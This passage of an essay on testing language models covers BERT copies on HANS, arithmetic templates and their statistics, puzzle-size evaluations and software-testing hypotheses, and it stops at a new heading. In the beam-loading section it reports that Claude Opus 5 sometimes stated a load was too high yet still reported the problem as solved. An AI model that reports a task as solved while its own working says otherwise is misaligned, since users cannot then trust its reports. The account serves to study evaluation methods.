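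Even in ordinary English, the simplest rule that fits the examples can be wrong. On one well-known test of language understanding, a system can score well by assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second sentence's words. That rule is far easier to state than the grammar of English.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started with the same BERT weights and saw the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

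On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates that keep the structure fixed and vary the words. For some templates, grammar gives a different answer from the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, one template pairs "The doctor visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctor", which doesn't follow. The only possible answers in HANS are that the second sentence follows or that it doesn't, so guessing would give 50%.

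| Test | Example | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI examples | varied sentences | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
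| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, the worst copy labelled the second sentence as following from the first every time, as the shortcut predicts. The best did only modestly better than guessing. All 100 copies failed on the passives, so comparing a hundred trained models would have given a developer no warning there either.

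Plus and quus agree on every tested case, whereas any two of these copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the standard examples on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong, and they split on the other 28%. A few of the 526 were pairs with many shared words and no implication, so the standard test did contain some evidence of the shortcut, but too little to affect the score. An earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite comes closer to Kripke's case. In 2018, Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on the usual test, but on one set of a different kind their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

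McCoy and colleagues suspected that training has many equally good stopping points and that chance determines which one a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies fits this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that made some use of grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins. Each basin is a region of weights with low training error, and a ridge of higher error lies between them.

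Differences between scores can also depend on the particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on paraphrase recognition. For the smaller model, test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution of such examples was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between runs was due to chance in the choice of test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs. Variation on this scale can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

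These models are all small and old, so their ranges don't show how much current models vary. McCoy and colleagues expected the spread to narrow if the training data covered more kinds of sentence, and developers have since trained on far more text. But the experiment does show that models can score equally on a standard test and behave differently elsewhere, even when their training was almost identical. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe therefore can't assume from a matching score that the old copy's other results still hold, and has to rerun the more specific tests on the copy that users will get.

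## School arithmetic templates: more instances against more templates

The HANS sentences that exposed BERT's shortcut came from templates, and researchers have since written templates for school arithmetic. Finding rare failures takes many questions, and one template for a word problem can easily generate thousands with known answers. But a model that solves one version of a problem will usually solve the next, so a thousand versions of one problem provide much less information than a thousand separate problems.

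### From a word problem to a template

GSM8K is a public set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Its test set is a fixed list of 1,319 questions, and some may have ended up in the training data of the models it tests. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, therefore turned 100 of these questions into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, added conditions that keep the problem solvable, and wrote a formula for the answer. Software testers use the axioms of a data type in much the same way. A short template of this kind might read:

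> [Name] bakes [t] trays of [r] rolls each and packs them all in bags of [b]. She sells every bag for [p] dollars. How much does she earn?

- Ranges: 20 women's names; t from 2 to 9; r is 12, 18 or 24; b is 4 or 6; p from 3 to 8
- Condition: b divides t × r
- Answer: p × t × r / b

In one instance, Maria bakes 3 trays of 12 rolls, packs them in bags of 6 and sells each bag for 4 dollars, earning 24 dollars. In another, Joan bakes 7 trays of 18 rolls, packs them in bags of 6 and sells each bag for 5 dollars, earning 105 dollars. The condition rules out 3 trays of 18 rolls in bags of 4, because they would fill 13.5 bags.

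The ranges allow 288 combinations of numbers, and the condition removes 24 of them. Pairing the remaining 264 with 20 names gives 5,280 instances. If the model always chooses its most likely token, a tester could settle the universal claim about this template by running them all. Templates with more variables can have millions of instances, so testers usually draw a random sample.

Most of the instances would be unnecessary if the model treated a name purely as a placeholder, because one name would then do for all 20. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to treat symbols this way if its training examples are numerous and varied enough. The simplified network has one layer of unlimited width, and only its final weights are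 trained, so the proof doesn't cover the models people use. It also wouldn't cover the numbers in a word problem, because the answer depends on them.

Templates can also contain mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that each template's original numbers met its conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten random instances of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) still found faults when they corrected the templates and translated them into 14 other languages for *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. One template asked how much more likely one roll of a die is than another. A ratio and a difference in percentage points were both correct answers, but the formula accepted only one of them. Such a fault affects every instance of its template, so one bad template in 100 can lower a perfect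 model's score by one percentage point, however many instances the tester runs.

### The 2024 results and what they meant

Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them. Each model's score varied between sets, although the problems required the same steps. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and around 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored above the middle of their range for the new versions.

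Other templates were harder. Some had two extra clauses, such as a second price change and a discount. Others included an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were a bit smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five from the total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Template instances | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
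|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to suggest that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. The large falls in the last column are hard to attribute to chance. The variation between sets and the smaller drop from the original questions are weaker evidence.

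Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13.5 points here, so the reported gap is about what we would expect. If the model had a 79.1% chance of passing each question, the standard deviation would have been larger, at 4.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a question should get every renamed version right, and someone who doesn't should get every version wrong. On that view, any variation needs explaining. That is a reasonable standard for reasoning, but the gap between the best and worst sets adds nothing to the observation that the model passes some versions of a problem and fails others.

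*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) raises a separate objection to the reported drop from the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although it came from only 100 questions. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, which they reject. The comparison can also be made by treating the original questions as one more set of instances. Gemma2-9B's original score is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average, Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average. This suggests a real drop for Gemma2-9B, but it is much weaker evidence than the original test implied, especially as Gemma2-9B is one of 25 models.

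The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, most models would show a drop. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models can handle numbers of this size, and they found that Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the templates. But in a problem with three calculations, where one error makes the final answer wrong, even that difference would account for nearly two of the eight points the model lost.

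*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 openly available models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. It found that many of the reported drops were statistically weak and attributed part of them to biases in the dataset, but it also identified some specific kinds of failure.

People still often cite the 2024 findings, as the blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out, but newer models do much better. On the corrected English templates, Enevoldsen and colleagues report 98.0% for Alibaba's openly available Qwen3.5-27B and 97.5% for a version with only 4 billion parameters. They didn't test the strongest commercial models.

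Across models and languages, scores on the new versions were still 3.1 points lower than on the original questions. The difference was smallest in English, at 1.7 points (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0), and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. If memorised test questions were the main cause, we would expect the largest difference in English, because GSM8K has been public in English for years. The estimates for individual languages are imprecise, but they give little support to the memorisation theory.

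### What a good score covers

A score of 98% on random instances supports the claim that the model will answer correctly about 98% of the time when someone picks one of these 100 templates at random and fills it in by its rule. The claim also depends on the oracle, the procedure for marking answers right or wrong. Enevoldsen and colleagues told models to put the final number in a box and counted an answer without a readable number as wrong. Models followed the instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, so the scores partly measure whether models follow formatting instructions.

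Even a perfect result on a single template establishes little. If a model passes all 20 instances, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that template is still about 14%, by the same formula as for a fixed list.

The tester can draw conclusions about other problems only by treating the templates as a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set, so the results can support an estimate for templates made from the other 1,219 questions, but not for school arithmetic as a whole, which includes reading bar charts, doing long division on paper and solving problems with more steps. Adding just two clauses to the same problems lowered Gemma2-9B's score from 79.1% to 41.8%.

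### Why more instances soon stop helping

Suppose a tester draws k templates at random from a large stock and runs m random instances of each. Let q be the model's pass rate on one template, meaning the share of all its instances that the model answers correctly. The variance of the overall score is then

(1/k) × [σ² + E[q(1 − q)] / m]

Here σ² is the variance of q between templates, which is large if the model passes some templates often and others rarely. E[q(1 − q)] is the average variance of a single pass or fail within a template, which is zero if the model either always passes or always fails any given template. Adding instances per template increases m and shrinks only the within-template term, while adding templates increases k and shrinks both terms.

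Enevoldsen and colleagues ran 20 instances of each of their 100 templates and calculated a standard error of 2.29 points for one model's score in one language. Going from 5 to 10 instances per template had reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 had reduced it by another 3%. Infinitely many instances would reduce it by only a further 3.4%, because differences between templates already accounted for 93% of the variance. Halving it would take about 400 templates, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of templates.

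These figures apply to claims about the wider stock of templates. If the claim covers only the 100 templates in the suite, differences between templates cause no sampling error, because all of them were tested. That leaves 7% of the variance, or a standard error of about 0.6 points. Running more instances therefore helps with claims about a known set of templates, but very little with claims about problems that nobody has turned into templates yet.

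Survey statisticians express the same point with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance compared with the same number of independent observations. Kaur recommends it for safety tests, where evaluators often write many prompts from a few templates. With m instances per template, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two instances of the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Even a small correlation matters. For 25 instances per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the prompts are worth less than a third of their number.

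The correlation in the arithmetic templates is higher, and can be calculated from the 93% figure. The variance within templates, divided by 20, makes up the other 7%, so the undivided variance is 7 × 20 = 140 on the same scale. That gives ρ = 93/(93 + 140), or about 0.4. The 2024 standard deviations for Gemma2-9B imply a similar value, 0.46. With 20 instances per template, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so the 2,000 prompts are equivalent to about 233 independent ones. The table compares this with other ways to build a suite.

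| Templates | Instances of each | Prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 8.6 | 233 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 20.6 | 243 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 400.6 | 250 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 769 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

With 100 templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed 250, however many instances each template has. Spreading the same 2,000 prompts over 400 templates more than triples the effective sample size. Running the prompts takes no more compute, but somebody has to write and check 300 more templates, whereas a program can generate extra instances automatically. This is probably why suites tend to have few templates and many instances.

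The best balance between instances and templates depends on what the generator varies and what the test is for. The current generator changes names, numbers and some of the setting. If it also changed the structure of a problem, instances of the same template would differ more and extra ones would be more informative, as Enevoldsen and colleagues note. Ten templates were enough to rank the models in almost the same order as all 100 did (correlation 0.96), because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Finding out roughly which models are better takes far fewer templates than stating a failure rate.

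If a model passed all 2,000 instances in a suite and the instances were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%. If the model always passed or always failed all instances of a template, the same result would amount to 100 passes, and the bound would be 3.0%. The correct bound lies between these, but the evaluator can't tell where from results that are all the same, and has to estimate ρ from other models or other tests. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template.

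### Searching a template for failures

If a model failed on 5 of the 5,280 bakery problems, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), search for such instances instead of sampling at random. Their search changes the details of a problem but not the steps needed to solve it.

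The method collects 200 instances of a template that the model answers correctly and records the model's activations as it writes each answer. For a new instance, it measures how far the activations are from those recorded for the correct answers, and treats a large distance as a sign of difficulty. On GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B had a greater distance than a correct one about 80% of the time. A simpler measure that compares only the words of the answers did almost as well, at 78%.

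The search then starts from one instance and changes one variable at a time, such as the number of trays. It uses a quick estimate based on the prompt alone to pick promising candidates, and adds some random ones to avoid getting stuck. The model answers these, and the 16 with the greatest distance go into the next round. After six of the 15 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically failed on all 16.

Mondorf and colleagues compared accuracy on all the instances their search tried with accuracy on an equal number of random instances. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell 9.0% from its level on the original questions under the search, but only 2.2% under random sampling. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop under the search, at 2.3%. All seven models tested date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

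Mondorf and colleagues say that the search captures robustness more accurately than random sampling, which is true if robustness means performance on the hardest versions of a problem. But the 9.0% isn't a better estimate of the failure rate than the 2.2%, because it depends on how the search picks its instances, and a more effective search would produce a larger drop from the same model. Random instances, ideally with numbers like those in real homework, are better for estimating how often a homework app will give wrong answers. But a single reproducible failure from the search refutes the claim that the model solves every instance of a template. The search is also more relevant if users have a reason to look for failures, as attackers do.

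A search that finds no failures is better evidence for the universal claim than the same number of passes on randomly chosen instances, but only if the search usually finds failures where they exist. An evaluator could measure this on small templates. For the bakery problem, the evaluator would run all 5,280 instances to find every failure, then check how often the search finds at least one when started from different instances. If it usually does, an unsuccessful search of a similar but much larger template is reasonable evidence that failures there are rare or absent.

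## Puzzle generators: one rule for every size

The templates made from GSM8K change the numbers in a problem but not its length. Other generators have a size setting, so the same rule produces a short puzzle at size 3 and a very long one at size 15. An evaluator can increase the size until a model starts to fail. In June 2025, researchers at Apple did this with four puzzles and concluded that the leading models had fundamental limits. Critics replied that some of the failures were due to the puzzles rather than the models.

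### Tower of Hanoi

The best known of the four, Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The usual solution moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the n − 1 disks onto the largest. If n disks take M(n) moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on one other peg. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

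*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with a blank for the puzzle size, n. The starting and final positions are fixed for each n, so each size has exactly one instance. The oracle is a simulator that replays the model's list of moves, rejects the answer at the first illegal move and checks that the last move reaches the required final position. It accepts solutions longer than the shortest.

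They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller relative of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. All are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight and none at nine. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy reached zero, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

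The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The language model Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, Lawsen intended it as a joke and it contains many mistakes. Some of its objections are nevertheless correct.

### Puzzles with no solution

In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Apple's generator set k to 2 for two or three pairs, and to 3 for more.

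Lawsen correctly objected that a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, confirm from the mathematical literature that the puzzle has a solution only up to five pairs with three seats, but always has one with four. From six pairs on, the simulator would therefore have failed any answer. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a revised version, though they explain the change by saying that a larger boat alters the structure of the puzzle. They also point out that models mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution of 11 moves exists, and the objection doesn't affect that result.

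Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of solvable versions, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. So more pairs don't always make this puzzle harder, and a failure at five pairs doesn't predict one at 100.

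Lawsen also claimed that models were given a score of zero when they correctly recognised that a puzzle was impossible. He gives no examples, and newer evidence from engineering problems suggests that we can't assume models recognise impossible problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, built a generator that uses two independent methods to calculate the load at which a steel beam collapses. The generator then sets the applied load a known percentage above or below that limit. Above the limit, one of the quantities the model has to report doesn't exist.

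Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 20 impossible beams and none of the 20 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 solved all the possible beams but rejected only one of the impossible ones, and in some replies it stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as solved. The problem text left one assumption unstated, and under another reading 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. But Opus 5 also accepted five of the six that are impossible under both readings. When Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether the load was feasible, it rejected every impossible one. The question in the River Crossing prompt, "How should they cross the river?", presupposes that they can, so a model might well offer a solution to a puzzle it would call impossible if asked directly.

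An evaluator can prevent this problem by having the generator check that each instance has a solution. Better still, the generator can deliberately include some impossible instances, with an oracle that passes a model for answering that they have no solution.

### Longer answers and more chances to slip

Larger puzzles also require a model to write more. At Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full list of moves for twelve disks but not for thirteen. The table shows how quickly the length grows. Its last two columns give the chance of a perfect answer from a model that gets each move right with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

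| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The objection about token limits is therefore correct for thirteen disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from the revised paper. But it doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes up 4% of the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models must repeat the whole list at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the failures began. He withdrew that assumption when readers pointed out that models don't do this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning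 of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later experiment in which the models never reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

Lawsen then argued that models stop early even when they could continue. His evidence is a Twitter user's rerun in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Dubach reports in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* that other critics make the same point. Stopping early would explain why the models wrote out less of their reasoning on larger puzzles, but one quotation doesn't show how often this happened. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves.

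Accumulated slips explain more of the results. R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to getting 99.3% of moves right. At the same rate per move, it would solve nine disks only 3.3% of the time, and there would be a 43% chance of all 25 attempts failing. So R1 could drop to zero at nine disks without becoming any worse at choosing a move. The calculation is rough, because real errors may cluster and the simulator accepts legal detours.

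Shojaee and colleagues consider it inconsistent that a model sometimes fails before move 50 with twelve disks but gets past move 100 with ten. Chance alone would produce this. If a model makes an error on 1% of moves, about 40% of its attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get past 100, whatever the number of disks.

They also reran R1 without random sampling, and it still failed at eight disks. They infer that sampling doesn't cause the collapse. That seems right, but a model can make errors without it. Each size has only one instance, and a model that always picks its most likely token should give nearly the same answer every time, so the rerun provides little more than one observation per size.

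Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and they concluded that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. Their experiment rules out the length of a single reply as the only cause, but it can't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to make at least 255 moves across its replies.

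### One method for every instance

Tower of Hanoi also has a solution that appears in many textbooks and works for any number of disks. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. A correct program shows that the model can reproduce the method, but not that it could have invented the method or can carry it out move by move.

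Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so asking for one would reveal little about reasoning. But if the models already know the method, it's unsurprising that putting it in the prompt didn't help. To answer this, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, and again found no improvement. But their instructions were to try possible moves and backtrack when stuck, so the model still had to do the search itself, which makes this a weaker test than giving it a finished procedure.

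When one known method solves a puzzle at every size, success on that puzzle also supports only limited conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing. An evaluator who had used only Tower of Hanoi could have concluded that the model had a general ability to plan.

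Some later generators vary more than n. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lets the evaluator choose the first and last pegs, and *Lost in Context* (2026) also lets the evaluator set the number of pegs. Neither change forces a model to use a new method, because the model can relabel the pegs or ignore a spare one. Random starting positions would be a bigger change. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so ten disks have 3^10, or 59,049, legal positions. The textbook solution covers only one route through them.

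### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported the same pattern on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small instances and then fell sharply, often by more than 50%. The study didn't include this year's strongest models, such as GPT-6-Astra, so it's unclear how large a puzzle they could solve.

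Accuracy plotted against puzzle size can fall abruptly even when a model handles each step equally well at every size. Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually with size and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching, but their own formula for Tower of Hanoi undermines this. It approximates the chance of success as p^(2^n − 1), where n is the number of disks and p is the chance of getting one step right. With p fixed at 99.9%, accuracy falls from 88% at seven disks to under 2% at twelve.

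### From size n to size n + 1

Passing puzzles of every size up to n implies nothing about size n + 1, as with addition and quus, unless the tester already knows something about the system. For example, if the tester knows a bound on the system's size, a theorem can determine how long the tests must be.

A tester can forecast results at larger sizes under a weaker assumption, that the chance of getting a move right doesn't depend on n. One more disk then roughly squares the success rate, because it doubles the number of moves and adds one. Suppose a model solves five disks in 25 out of 25 attempts. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is 89%. A model at that bound would solve six disks 78% of the time, eight disks 37% and nine disks 14%. A perfect record at one size is compatible with frequent failure four sizes later, even if the model remains just as likely to get each move right. The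 tester can check the assumption by comparing the forecast with results at intermediate sizes, but it may still fail at larger ones, for example when the list of moves no longer fits in the output.

Failures support a firmer conclusion. If a model fails all 25 attempts at nine disks, its success rate at that size is probably below 11%, and the claim that it reliably solves the puzzle at every size is false. But the model may still have a method and make mistakes in carrying it out, just as someone who knows long multiplication will usually make a mistake with two 50-digit numbers.

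An evaluator can test whether a model has a method by keeping the answer short while n grows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The prompt gives a rule for finding which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The disks have scrambled labels, which makes a memorised list of moves less useful. *LEAD* (2026) starts the model from a position in the middle of the game. If a model's accuracy on such questions stays high as n increases, the model probably has a rule that works for every size and sometimes makes mistakes applying it.

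In that case, better error control may be enough to solve larger puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models, which completed without error a task of more than a million steps, the length of Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. If accuracy on single moves falls as n increases, correcting occasional errors won't be enough, and the evaluator has better grounds to say that the model's method doesn't extend to larger puzzles.

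## Data types, state machines and sorting networks: assumptions that make a finite suite conclusive

A model that solves a puzzle at every size up to n may still fail at n + 1, and no list of passes can rule this out by itself. Software testers have worked out which assumptions would make a finite set of passes prove that an ordinary program is correct. Some of these assumptions are guesses about the program, while others follow from how it was built.

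### Axioms as templates

*Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* (Gaudel and Le Gall, 2008) uses the example of a container, which holds whole numbers in no particular order and may hold the same number several times. A tester can build any container by starting with the empty one, written [], and adding numbers. For example, 3::5::[] is the container made by adding 5 and then 3. The program must also provide isin(x, c), which reports whether container c holds the number x, and remove(x, c), which takes one copy of x out of c.

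Six axioms specify these operations for all numbers x and y and every container c:

- isin(x, []) = false
- isin(x, y::c) = true, if x = y
- isin(x, y::c) = isin(x, c), if x ≠ y
- remove(x, []) = []
- remove(x, y::c) = c, if x = y
- remove(x, y::c) = y::remove(x, c), if x ≠ y

Replacing the variables in an axiom with values gives a test. For example, putting 1 for both x and y and 2::[] for c in the second axiom gives isin(1, 1::2::[]) = true. The exhaustive test set contains every such instance of every axiom. It is infinite, so nobody can run all of it, but it defines exactly which tests a correct program has to pass.

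To get a finite suite, the tester has to assume something about the program. A uniformity hypothesis says that if the program passes one test from a stated subdomain, it passes every test in it. If the tester assumes this for each axiom, six tests are enough. For instance, the test isin(1, 0::3::[]) = isin(1, 3::[]) stands for every case in which the number sought differs from the one added last.

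Gaudel and Le Gall think such hypotheses are often too strong, and weaken them with a method called unfolding. In the third axiom, the container c may be empty, its latest number may be x, or its latest number may be something else. Testing these cases separately replaces one test with three and brings in larger containers. The tester can split the last case again, and repeating this forever would produce something very close to the exhaustive set. In their experience, one or two rounds satisfy test engineers and detect faults very well, but this is an empirical finding about the programs they tested.

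A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that if a program passes every test up to size k, it passes tests of every size. Suppose a program stores each container in an array with five slots and ignores any number added when the array is full. If the size of a test is the number of entries in the largest container it mentions, the program passes every test up to size 5. At size 6, isin(6, 6::5::4::3::2::1::[]) should be true, but the program never stored the 6 and returns false. Some tests of size 6 still miss the bug. For example, removing 6 from the same container gives the right answer, because only the other five numbers should be left.

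Testers usually combine the two hypotheses. If a tester assumes that 0, 1 and 2 can stand for all other numbers and that size 5 can stand for all larger sizes, the suite has 2,184 tests, and the faulty program passes them all. Testing up to size 6 takes 6,558 tests and exposes the bug, but a program with a six-slot array would pass those too. Gaudel and Le Gall advise testers to choose k using some knowledge of the code, such as its array sizes. If a tester reads the code and finds no limit, that supports the regularity hypothesis in a way that test results cannot.

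Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues, in *Using Formal Specifications to Support Testing*, credit Tony Hoare with comparing a test to the base case of a proof by induction. The hypothesis is then the inductive step, which is usually the hard part. Stronger hypotheses reduce the number of tests needed. An exhaustive test set needs only the weakest hypotheses, while the strongest hypothesis, that the program is correct, requires no tests. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, therefore argues that nobody should present a test set without its hypotheses. Together, the tests and hypotheses must establish as much as Goodenough and Gerhart's ideal test.

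### When every instance passes and the program is still wrong

Even a program that passed the whole exhaustive test set could be wrong in two ways.

A program might hold values that can't be written as any expression in the specification. Suppose a container program inserts each added number in sorted order so that it can find numbers quickly. It can also load a container from a file, an operation that isn't in the specification, but it leaves those numbers in the order of the file. Every test uses containers built by adding numbers, so every test passes. But isin may miss a number in a loaded container, because it searches as if the numbers were sorted.

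The program might also depend on hidden state. If it counts its own calls and gives wrong answers after the ten-thousandth, it passes each test when the tester restarts it first, but may fail the same test after ten thousand calls without a restart. Gaudel and Le Gall rule out both problems by assuming that the program is deterministic, that its results don't depend on unspecified internal state, and that the specified operations can produce every value it uses. Under these assumptions, and if the tester can compare any two results, the program passes the exhaustive test set if and only if it is correct.

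Comparing results can be difficult. *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) sketches a faulty program for stacks. A stack is a pile of items in which push adds an item on top, pop takes the top one off and top reads it. The program also keeps a counter that starts at 2, goes up by 1 with each push and is set to 0 by each pop. When the counter is 1, top returns the height of the stack instead of the top item.

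Pushing 1, pushing 2 and then popping should leave the same stack as pushing 1 alone. A careful tester would compare the heights of the two stacks, then read and pop their items one by one. The tester would find no difference, because the counter is never 1 during this check. But if the tester pushes 0 onto both stacks and reads the top, the first returns 2 and the second returns 0. To be certain that two stacks are the same, the tester would have to try every sequence of operations on them, and there are infinitely many.

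A common way of reducing the number of tests misses the same bug. Push alone can produce every possible stack, so testers may leave out pop when they build stacks for their tests, and Bernot and colleagues mostly do this in their own tool. On a stack built only by pushing, the counter is always above 2, so reading the top item always gives the right answer.

### State machines with a known number of states

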